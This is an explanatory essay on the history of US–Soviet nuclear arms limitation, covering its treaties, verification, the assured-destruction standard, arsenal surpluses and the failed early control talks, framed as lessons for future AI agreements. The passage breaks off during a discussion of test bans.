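# Nuclear arms limitation between oversized arsenals, and its lessons for agreements on AI

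## What were the superpowers trying to limit?

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) on their long-range nuclear weapons in Helsinki in November 1969. In May 1972 the talks produced the first formal agreements to limit such weapons: a treaty on missile defences and a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. By then each country had far more warheads than it needed to deter the other. More treaties followed over the next four decades, and the last of them, New START, expired on 5 February 2026.

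People who work on AI governance have taken an interest in this history. The two governments distrusted each other, the technology moved quickly, and both sides had deployed the weapons before any rules about them existed. States that want an agreement on advanced AI may face similar conditions, and the nuclear treaties offer a long, well-documented record of how governments responded.

### Three kinds of weapon

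In these talks, a strategic weapon is a nuclear weapon that can reach the other superpower's homeland. There are three kinds. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launch from land, mostly from silos, which are hardened vertical shafts in the ground. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) launch from tubes in a submarine's hull. Heavy bombers carry bombs or cruise missiles.

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), the SALT text on offensive missiles, counted a land-based missile as intercontinental if its range exceeded the shortest distance between the north-eastern edge of the continental United States and the north-western edge of the Soviet Union, about 5,500 kilometres. This definition excluded Soviet missiles that could hit Paris but not New York. It also excluded American weapons in Europe that could hit Soviet territory from close by, and the Soviet side resented that exclusion.

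A silo cannot move, so an enemy who knows where it is can aim at it. A submarine at sea is very hard to find, so its missiles are the most likely to survive an attack. Bombers are slow, but a government can recall them after take-off, unlike missiles. They also need weapons on board. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their nuclear weapons in storage, from which crews could load hundreds within days or weeks.

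The two countries had built different mixes of missiles and bombers. In 1972 the Soviet Union had 1,618 ICBM launchers and the United States 1,054, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), a catalogue of treaties for members of Congress. The United States was well ahead in bombers. A cap on any one kind of weapon would therefore have restricted one side more than the other.

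### Launchers and warheads

A warhead is the part of a weapon that explodes, and a launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a missile is fired. The same number of launchers can hold very different numbers of warheads. *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of New START's expiry, reports that the United States has 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and that about half of them could carry three. Putting three warheads on 200 of those missiles would raise the total from 400 warheads to 800 without any new silos. The work would be slow and expensive, but satellite images would show the same number of silos afterward. American submarine missiles carry four or five warheads on average and could carry eight.

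Negotiators in the 1970s counted launchers anyway, because satellites can photograph large, fixed silos but can't see inside a missile's nose cone. Woolf (2026) points out in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the agreements of that decade therefore allowed the number of deployed warheads to grow.

Later treaties did limit warheads, using counting rules, which are agreed conventions for assigning a number to something hard to observe directly. START I, the 1991 reduction treaty, gave every type of missile a fixed number of warheads. If the number for a type was ten, each deployed launcher for that type counted as ten, whatever was inside. The treaty also counted many bombers as carrying fewer weapons than they could, so a side at the limit of 6,000 "attributed" warheads could deploy 8,000 or 9,000 weapons. New START, signed in 2010, dropped the fixed numbers for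 missiles and had each side declare the warheads actually on them, but it counted every bomber as one warhead regardless of its load. The figures in these treaties are therefore legal quantities that can differ substantially from the number of weapons in the field.

### Deterrence, and two ways to unsettle it

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that the harm from the response would outweigh any gain from the attack. A first strike opens a nuclear exchange, and its natural target is the other side's nuclear forces, since weapons it destroys can't be used to retaliate. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive. A country has second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. If both countries have this capability, neither gains by striking first.

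In the 1960s, American planners set a standard for how much retaliation was enough and called it assured destruction. Any weapons beyond a stated standard like this are surplus. Parity, meaning rough equality between the two forces, is a different test, and a country can fail it while still being fully able to retaliate. Parity still mattered a great deal politically. The 1972 freeze allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States, and Congress responded with the Jackson amendment, which required equal limits in all future agreements.

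An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. A small system does little harm to deterrence on its own, but it can undermine deterrence when combined with a first strike. Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and country B has 100 interceptors that never miss. If A fires everything, 900 warheads get through. But if B attacks first and destroys 900 of A's warheads on the ground, B can intercept the remaining 100. A cannot know how well the interceptors work, so it will plan for the bad case and build more warheads.

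This is why the ABM Treaty of 1972 barred each side from any "defense of the territory of its country" and allowed only small local sites. The same reasoning is still used against Golden Dome, the current American plan for a layered shield with weapons in space. The Federation of American Scientists describes the plan's most ambitious version as "fundamentally incompatible with the idea of accepted mutual vulnerability". There is also a serious case for missile defence. Deterrence offers no protection once it has failed, and after 1991 American governments worried increasingly about a handful of missiles from a smaller country, against which a modest defence might work. Russia replied that the United States could expand a modest defence later.

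The second technology, multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at its own target. American work on MIRVs began partly as an answer to missile defence, since more warheads can overwhelm the interceptors. The greater danger was that they made missiles in silos easier to destroy. If two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles, all in silos, an attacker must use at least one missile for every missile it destroys, and more if some miss, so it uses up its own force at least as fast as it destroys the enemy's. If every missile instead carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at each silo, it needs only 200 missiles to cover all 1,000 silos and keeps 800 in reserve. Striking first then gives an advantage, at least on paper. Each government can also work out that the other has the same advantage, which in a crisis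 is a reason to fire before its own missiles are destroyed.

The sum leaves out submarines, and the American debate over SALT II, the 1979 treaty, was largely about that omission. Critics warned of a "window of vulnerability" because large Soviet missiles could carry so many warheads that they might threaten every American ICBM at once, even under equal limits on launchers. The treaty's supporters answered that the United States had more bombers than the Soviet Union and more warheads on submarines, which a first strike could not destroy. The supporters had the stronger argument about whether the United States could still retaliate, but the silos were no safer, and fear for them was enough to sustain calls for more weapons.

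### Limits, cuts and abolition

Arms control covers several aims that are easily confused. Arms limitation caps the number of weapons, and the cap may be at or above the existing number. Arms reduction lowers the existing number, and disarmament eliminates either all weapons or a whole class of them.

SALT II mainly limited arsenals rather than reducing them, and some analysts opposed it because its ceilings matched what the two sides had already deployed. START I and New START reduced deployed weapons, but START I let the parties store most of the missiles they took out of service and keep the warheads or put them on other missiles. Stored weapons raise the problem of breakout, in which one side rapidly exceeds the agreed limits before the other can respond. New START addressed part of this problem with a separate ceiling that included empty launchers, so that neither country could keep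 a large stock of them ready to fill.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 came closest to disarmament. It abolished a class of ground-launched missiles with ranges just below the strategic threshold. The Soviet Union agreed to destroy about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, but both could keep the warheads and guidance systems for other uses.

Governments still speak of abolishing nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, repeated his country's position that they should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time", according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But when he met Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that month, the three agreed only to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, with no steps towards limits on arsenals. Such risk reduction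 tries to prevent accidents and misreadings without limiting the weapons themselves. An early example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up.

### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about the other side's forces, and verification means judging from that information whether the other side is keeping the agreement. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, stresses that this judgement is as much political as technical, because the data usually leave some doubt and the treaty's wording sometimes does too. Leaders have to decide how much an ambiguous activity matters.

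New START shows the difference between monitoring and verification. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 and stopped sending data. American agencies kept monitoring from a distance, and the State Department concluded in its 2024 compliance report that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of that year. Monitoring had produced an estimate with a margin of error. Deciding whether to treat a possible small excess as a serious breach was a matter of verification. The United States had generally considered a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, even if it could not catch every violation.

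National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, which watch the other side from outside its territory. Both superpowers would have run them with or without a treaty. On-site inspection puts foreign or international inspectors inside a facility covered by an agreement, and it needs the host's consent. It also raises a problem that recurs throughout the subject, called the transparency-security trade-off. Information that proves compliance may also help the other side to attack or compete. When the Senate debated New START, some critics asked whether the United States would learn enough from its inspections, while others asked whether Russia would learn too much.

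### The agreements

The main agreements, with the limits and dates that the Congressional Research Service gives for the treaties from 1972 onwards, are these:

| Signed | Agreement | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | Still in force |
| 1972 | ABM Treaty | Missile defences: two sites per side, cut to one in 1974 | Ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew |
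| 1972 | SALT I Interim Agreement | Numbers of ICBM and SLBM launchers | Five-year term ended in 1977; both sides went on observing it |
| 1979 | SALT II | ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers: 2,400 per side, falling to 2,250 | Never entered into force |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of about 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | Lapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew |
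| 1991 | START I | 6,000 attributed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers per side | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| 2010 | New START | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers per side; 800 launchers and bombers including non-deployed ones | In force from 2011 to 5 February 2026 |

Unlike the other entries in the table, the first, the test ban, limited no weapons. Because it left underground testing legal, it also did little to slow the growth of the arsenals. Woolf treats it mainly as a response to worldwide alarm about radioactive fallout. Two later treaties are missing from the table. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but never took effect. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads without defining which warheads counted, and it had no verification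 provisions of its own.

The dates in the table show that no treaty on offensive strategic weapons was legally in force from 1977, when the Interim Agreement's term ended, until START I took effect in 1994. What restraint there was in those years came from political choice. The record is therefore patchier than the Federation of American Scientists suggested when New START ended, when it wrote that strategic weapons were without a treaty-bound cap for the first time since 1972. None of these treaties capped stored warheads or short-range nuclear weapons meant for the battlefield.

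## How far did the arsenals exceed what deterrence needed?

In 1967 the United States could have lost four-fifths of the nuclear weapons it kept on alert and still met its own published standard for deterring a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union had no such margin in the early 1960s but had one by the end of the 1970s. Both statements depend on a definition of "enough" that some American strategists never accepted.

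### The assured destruction standard

Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a basis for deciding how many missiles to buy. In a November 1962 memorandum to President Kennedy, he suggested that destroying about 25 per cent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people, and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". He conceded that nobody could state the right level precisely. Once American forces could do this much damage after absorbing a first strike, the Pentagon would have to justify any additional offensive weapons by how far they limited damage to the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) reprints the passage and the Pentagon's supporting calculations.

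The standard later became less demanding. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in McNamara's Systems Analysis Office, wrote in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971) that officials had settled on the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the population and 50 per cent of industry. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the book, they called this a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense" and said the president and Congress had accepted it.

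To apply the standard, McNamara's analysts estimated the damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads exploding on Soviet cities. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT. One version of their results, which assumes that few people have fallout shelters, runs as follows:

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
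|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry. The next 300 would raise the share destroyed to 74 percent, and another 1,200 would raise it only to 80 percent, because the attacker runs out of large cities. McNamara noted that beyond about 850 warheads, the remaining targets have fewer than 20,000 inhabitants each. He placed the point of diminishing returns, the "knee" of the curve, at 400 warheads.

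Industrial damage has an obvious knee, beyond which more warheads add little. Deaths level off much more gradually, and going from 400 warheads to 800 would kill another 26 million people. Choosing 400 therefore meant deciding that the extra destruction was not worth the cost of the extra missiles. Enthoven and Smith gave much the same reason for stopping there.

The estimates were also uncertain. A later version put deaths from 100 warheads at 37 million instead of 25 million, and a national shelter programme would have reduced deaths from 68 million to 51 million in an attack with 400 warheads. McKinzie and colleagues at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, simulated an attack on Russian cities with the 192 warheads of a single modern submarine. They got about 18 million deaths if everyone was inside reinforced concrete buildings and 54 million if the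 explosions started mass fires. Using the fire model, they calculated that 51 warheads of 475 kilotons would threaten a quarter of Russia's population. Russia has far fewer people than the Soviet Union had, but the result suggests that 400 megatons was, if anything, more than the standard required.

### Comparing warheads of different sizes

Few warheads have a yield of exactly one megaton, so analysts convert them into equivalent megatons. The radius at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the yield. The area it covers grows with the square of that radius, and so with the yield to the power 2/3. For *N* warheads of *Y* megatons each:

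equivalent megatons = *N* × *Y*^(2/3)

A one-megaton warhead has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton warhead but destroys only about 4.6 times the area. Several small warheads therefore do more damage to cities than one large warhead of the same total yield.

A submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying ten 40-kiloton warheads, has 160 warheads. The United States armed its Poseidon submarines roughly this way in the 1970s. Each warhead yields 0.04 megatons, which converts to 0.04 to the power 2/3, or about 0.117 equivalent megatons. The submarine therefore carries about 19 equivalent megatons, although its total yield is only 6.4 megatons. About 21 such submarines would carry 400 equivalent megatons. The 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended a force of 31 submarines.

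A fair measure of surplus has to allow for losses, because the 400 warheads in McNamara's table are those that reach their targets. A country needs to own more than that, since an enemy may destroy some on the ground and others will fail or be stopped by defences. If half of a force survives a first strike and 80 per cent of the survivors reach their targets, delivering 400 one-megaton warheads takes a force of 1,000.

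### What the two sides had

The American forces of the late 1960s passed this test easily. McNamara (1967), in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech, listed 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs, 656 missiles on 41 submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. The weapons on alert alone numbered more than 2,200 and averaged over a megaton each. If 80 per cent of them had failed to arrive, 440 would still have reached their targets.

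The total stockpile was much larger, with 25,540 warheads in 1962, a peak of 31,255 in 1967, 26,516 in 1972 and 23,317 in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). But these totals are a poor guide to the strategic surplus because they include thousands of short-range weapons that could not reach the Soviet Union from American soil. Henry Kissinger recalled in 1979 that the United States had about 2,000 strategic missiles and bombs in 1962 and 7,000 to 8,000 in 1973, as quoted in Leitenberg's *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (1985). If his figures are right, the strategic force more than tripled while the total stockpile grew by less than a tenth.

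Moscow did not publish a comparable series, so the Soviet figures are outside estimates. CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* gives 3,322 Soviet warheads for 1962 and 6,129 for 1965. World stockpiles peaked in 1986 at almost 64,500 warheads, according to The Diplomat's *Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Past and Present* (2013). Subtracting the American warheads and the small British, French and Chinese arsenals leaves roughly 40,000 for the Soviet Union. Kristensen and Norris's *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (2013) puts the world peak at more than 70,000 because it includes retired warheads that were still intact.

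Kissinger estimated that only 60 or 70 of the Soviet Union's weapons could reach the United States in 1962. McNamara, in an interview for WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, remembered about 300 Soviet strategic warheads against some 6,000 American ones in 1961. Their counts differ widely, but on either one the American lead was at least twenty to one. McNamara's analysts estimated that 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill 42 per cent of Americans and destroy 39 per cent of industry, and that destroying half of industry would take 200. By Kissinger's count, then, the Soviet Union had no more weapons than deterrence needed in 1962, even if all of them had reached their targets.

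By 1972 the Soviet Union was well ahead of the United States in ICBM launchers, and its later growth was mostly in warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) gives Soviet figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a defence industry adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee. In 1986 the Soviet Union had 1,398 ICBMs, fewer than in 1972. Multiplying out the warheads and yields that Podvig lists for each type gives about 4,100 equivalent megatons, not counting submarines and bombers. That is about ten times the 400 that McNamara had judged enough for deterrence.

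### Why the building continued

The Pentagon planned against pessimistic assumptions. McNamara said in 1967 that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case", which could greatly change how large an arsenal deterrence seemed to need. A comment on his earlier proposal for 1,200 Minuteman missiles, in the Office of the Historian's collection, compares the retaliation the United States could expect to deliver in 1969 with what it could deliver if a great deal went wrong. On the expected figures, the other American forces would kill 47 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 57 per cent of industry without any Minutemen. On the pessimistic figures, those forces would kill 17 per cent and destroy 30 per cent. Adding 950 Minutemen raised the pessimistic results to 25 and 45 per cent, and adding 1,200 instead raised them to 30 and 51 per cent.

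The standard required no Minuteman missiles under the expected conditions and about a thousand under the pessimistic ones. The official who wrote the comment asked, 'How much "assurance" of how much destruction is enough?' Kermit Gordon, the budget director, told President Johnson that the 950 missiles already approved would "virtually meet" the objective even under pessimistic conditions. But he recommended only that the Air Force deploy the missiles more slowly, and left the target of 1,200 in place (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). The United States eventually stopped at 1,000.

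Forecasts of Soviet forces had a similar effect. In 1974 American intelligence made a high forecast of 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s and a low forecast of about 7,000. Podvig found that Soviet planners had intended to reach 6,200 to 6,500 in the early 1980s and stay there. The low forecast was close to the truth, but a government that prepares for the worst case builds enough weapons to counter the high one.

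Military services and manufacturers also pushed for more weapons. According to the *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, the Air Force asked early in the Kennedy administration for 600 Minutemen on top of the 600 already on order, while McNamara proposed 100. The Soviet leadership approved three different multiple-warhead ICBMs at once. In Podvig's account, it did so largely to satisfy the rival bureaus that designed them and to save money on converting silos. The number of short-range weapons in Europe was based on even less analysis. A former official interviewed for WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe* said that planners had picked it "out of the air".

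Missile defence gave each side another reason to expand. By December 1966 the Soviet Union had started to deploy an ABM system around Moscow, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966). McNamara recommended putting multiple warheads on Poseidon and on some Minuteman missiles. In another *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, he warned that the Soviet Union had essentially the same need for a deterrent as the United States. It would likewise respond to an effective American defence by enlarging its own force, and "we would be no better off than we were before".

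War plans raised the requirement further. Leitenberg found that American targeting had concentrated on Soviet military forces since the early 1950s. An arsenal meant to destroy enemy weapons grows whenever the enemy's arsenal does, whereas the number of cities to target hardly changes. Aiming two warheads at each of the roughly 1,400 Soviet silos of the late 1970s would take 2,800 accurate warheads, and every new silo would add two more. The Soviets could also harden their silos. An American missile that could probably destroy a silo built to withstand a pressure of 300 pounds per square inch would probably fail against one built for 2,000.

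Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep building. The National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability During Middle Cold War* (2021) observes that neither superpower wanted to be "inferior" and both sought an advantage. According to the Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials told American interviewers after the Cold War that the high command had seen the American ICBM fields as first-strike weapons. The same interviews describe a 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study that concluded Moscow could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

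Podvig's documents support the view that the Soviet motive was defensive. In the late 1960s Soviet officials fought what insiders called a "small civil war" over strategy. Their silos were so weak that the missiles were useful mainly for striking first. The side that wanted a force able to retaliate won, and the Soviet Union spent heavily on harder silos, guidance systems that would work after a nearby explosion, and mobile missiles. Podvig still thinks the main cause of the buildup was the inertia of the military-industrial complex, which nobody in the Soviet system could contain.

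### Was there a surplus at all?

The best argument against calling these arsenals excessive is that the number of weapons needed depends on what they are for. Under assured destruction, their purpose is to deter a deliberate attack by threatening the attacker's society as a whole. Strategists who wanted nuclear weapons to do more than this concluded that more were needed, and some of them thought that even deterrence was harder to achieve than it looked.

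Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, argued from the 1950s that analysts should count only the weapons that would survive a surprise attack, receive their orders and get through the defences. A 1959 RAND critique of "minimum deterrence", published by The Black Vault, adds that in a severe crisis Soviet leaders might think waiting more dangerous than striking, and that the prospect of losing ten million people might not stop them.

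McNamara's standard already accounted for much of this, since it required retaliation after a first strike. Wohlstetter's test matters more for the Soviet arsenal. In 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,200 ICBMs, but most were in silos that could withstand only about 30 pounds per square inch of blast pressure, so far fewer would have survived an American attack. Podvig estimates that by 1979 about 300 would have survived, more than 200 of them with multiple warheads. Even if all 200 had been the type with the smallest load, four warheads of 0.4 megatons each, they would have carried about 430 equivalent megatons. Soviet submarines would have added to that. By then both sides had enough for retaliation on Wohlstetter's own terms, though the Soviet margin on land was much smaller than the raw totals suggest.

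Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who became a leading critic of the arms treaties, built on the fear of a "window of vulnerability". He argued that after destroying most American ICBMs, the Soviet Union could threaten American cities with the missiles it had held back. A president might then decide not to retaliate with submarines and bombers, because doing so would bring about the destruction of those cities. Moscow could exploit that reluctance in a crisis without firing anything. Leitenberg sets Nitze's case against that of McGeorge Bundy, Richard Garwin and others, who replied that such an attack would probably fail and that no Soviet leader could count on the Americans not to retaliate. They thought the United States needed only a secure capacity for assured destruction.

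The military danger that Nitze described did not exist when he described it, because Soviet missiles were not accurate enough. American intelligence estimated that the improved missiles of the late 1970s would land, on average, within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. In Soviet tests the figure was 350 to 400 metres, a large difference when the target is a hardened silo. In 1981 American analysts thought that a Soviet attack could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman force, but Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached this capability in 1991. American officials could not have known this at the time, and technical evidence cannot settle how a president would react.

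More recent scholars have asked why both sides kept competing when each could already destroy the other. Green, in *The Revolution that Failed*, challenges the theory that large, secure arsenals make further competition pointless. He focuses on 1969 to 1979, when the United States in particular kept seeking better forces. Green and the political scientist Austin Long have also argued that Soviet leaders late in the Cold War doubted whether enough of their weapons would survive an American strike. Those doubts had some basis. By Podvig's figures, the number of Soviet ICBMs that could survive such a strike fell after 1979 as American missiles became more accurate. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the START negotiations, finds that Washington used the talks to tip the nuclear balance in its favour.

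This work shows that leaders cared about relative advantage and did not regard the contest as settled. It is much weaker evidence that the extra weapons would have protected anyone. The Systems Analysis Office estimated that a nuclear exchange would kill very large numbers of Americans and Soviets whether the United States defended no cities, 25 or about 52. There is also no fixed level of forces that is enough to limit damage, because the other side can offset each improvement by adding weapons. The arsenals were much larger than retaliation required. Strategists who denied this were judging them by their ability to limit damage, a goal that neither country could reach while the other kept building.

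In 1983 a presidential commission led by Brent Scowcroft reviewed the supposed vulnerability of the American ICBMs. It concluded that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible and that it was acceptable for one part of the force to be vulnerable as long as the others were safe. It also recommended deploying the new MX missile in the existing silos.

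## Why did negotiations fail for seventeen years, and what broke the deadlock in 1963?

When the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed limits on nuclear weapons, neither had a surplus. In June 1946 the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs, and a year later the United States still had fewer than 20. Their talks failed for seventeen years, mainly over inspection. American governments would not give up weapons unless inspectors inside the Soviet Union could confirm that it was doing the same. Soviet governments thought inspectors would expose the weaker side to attack. The deadlock broke in 1963, when both settled for banning only the nuclear tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.

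### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which consultants under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer submitted to the State Department in March 1946, set out the main American scheme. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic industries run by national governments, so they proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. Cheating would then be easier to spot, because any such plant in a government's hands would be a violation, and nobody would need to establish what the government intended. The consultants also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed.

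President Truman's representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, took a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June. In his speech, reproduced in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. He estimated that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months. That left little time for debate, so he wanted to bar Security Council members from vetoing penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working.

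Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order in a draft convention, which he summarised again at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). Under the draft, states would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six, and the veto would stay. The United States was the only country that had any bombs to destroy.

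Gromyko argued that control had no purpose until there was a ban to enforce. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he said that work on inspection could continue after the ban took effect, and pointed to the existing agreement against using poison gas, which had no inspectors. When critics objected that a government might break the ban in secret, he answered that one could say the same of any treaty. This was his weakest point, because a country that discovers a breach of most treaties has time to respond, but in a world that had otherwise given up atomic bombs, a few hidden ones might have decided a war.

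The American sequence was also flawed, because one of its first steps was a survey of uranium supplies. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process with its own bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained at the time that the Soviet Union held only "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

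The Soviet Union softened its stated position. In November 1946 Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection, and Soviet delegates later agreed that the ban and the controls could begin simultaneously, according to a 1949 parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand. But the historian David Holloway examined Stalin's cables for the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* and found no proof in them that Stalin thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and having a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan helped him deny the United States any political gain from its nuclear monopoly.

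The UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They find plenty of bad diplomacy. Baruch rewrote the consultants' scheme partly out of vanity, then spent months fighting over the veto, which hardly mattered because the only real penalty for a great power was war, and no veto could prevent that. But Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably have failed too. Many American officials believed they needed the bomb to defend Europe, and Stalin was determined to have his own. Any monitoring thorough enough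 to reassure Washington would also have looked to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

They acknowledge that they rely on a single case and thin Soviet evidence. Holloway's documents support their view of Stalin, as does Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

### Inspection or espionage?

The Soviet Union had a practical reason to fear inspection. Inspectors would learn where its atomic plants were, and American bombers could then destroy them. Some prominent Americans, including General Curtis LeMay, openly favoured attacking before the Soviet Union acquired the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed by the United States. Talks on international control also carried a risk for the United States, because they might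 have revealed how few bombs it had.

Proposals to limit conventional forces failed over the same dispute. In 1948 the Soviet Union suggested that the great powers cut their forces by a third, and Western governments refused because nobody could verify the cuts. In 1949 France suggested that governments collect and verify figures on existing forces. The Soviet Union refused because the plan contained no cuts and, it said, would serve only to gather intelligence. *The Diplomacy of Disarmament* (Nogee, 1960) recounts both episodes.

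Meanwhile the growing stockpiles were making abolition impossible to verify. Nogee describes what Western officials called the "point of no return", after which so much bomb material existed that no inspector could account for all of it. Both countries had passed this point by the early 1950s. If a country had made enough material for 1,000 bombs and inspectors could trace 95 per cent of it, the rest would still be enough for 50 bombs.

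In its proposals of 10 May 1955, the Soviet government publicly acknowledged that no inspector could find every hidden bomb. It offered control posts at ports, railway junctions and airfields, where foreign observers could watch for armies massing to attack. This was a real concession on inspection, though it kept foreigners well away from most military sites. The proposals also accepted several Western positions, including ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They called for an early end to nuclear tests, a ban on using nuclear weapons once three-quarters of the troop cuts were complete, and elimination of the weapons after the cuts were finished. The United States did not take up the offer. In September it put a reservation on all its own earlier disarmament proposals, including some that the Soviet Union had just moved towards.

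By then President Eisenhower had made a different offer. At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, he proposed that the two countries give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph their territory. According to *Open Skies*, a study of the proposal and its later revival, he meant to test whether the Soviet Union was serious about disarmament and to lift the secrecy around its forces.

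Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, turned the idea down the same evening. The State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records his objection that the flights would only let intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, called the plan "spying", as Time later reported. The exchange was equal in form, but the United States stood to gain more from it, because most Soviet bases were secret, while anyone could learn a great deal about American bases from maps and newspapers.

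Khrushchev's son Sergei later gave another reason in American Heritage's *Day We Shot Down U-2*. The Americans assumed that the Soviet Union was hiding something dangerous, but "the Soviets' secret was that they had nothing to hide". Khrushchev feared that the West might strike first if it saw how weak his forces were. Sergei wrote this long after the events, but it is consistent with the balance of forces. By any estimate, the Soviet Union had far fewer weapons that could reach the other side, and a small force is easier to destroy once the attacker knows where its weapons are.

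The charge of espionage was partly right, since a photograph of a bomber base is as useful to a targeting officer as to a treaty inspector. But secrecy also harmed the Soviet Union. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, told Khrushchev in the early 1960s that security officials who did not know what the other side was doing would "assume the worst".

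By concealing its military weakness, the Soviet Union gave the United States a reason to build more weapons. Early in 1960 a joint State and Defense Department study under Charles Coolidge, attached to the defence secretary's *Letter From Gates to Herter*, warned that within about two years Soviet missiles might be able to destroy most American bombers and the main American cities. The Soviet Union had nothing close to such a force. Coolidge advised the United States to strengthen its own forces and to refuse any limits on them until it had done so.

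### From all nuclear tests to some

A nuclear explosion is much harder to hide than a stored warhead, which gives off almost nothing detectable from another country. An explosion sends waves through air, water or rock, and in the open it scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. Governments also had a political reason to start with tests. In March 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific had reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and people in many countries were demanding an end to testing.

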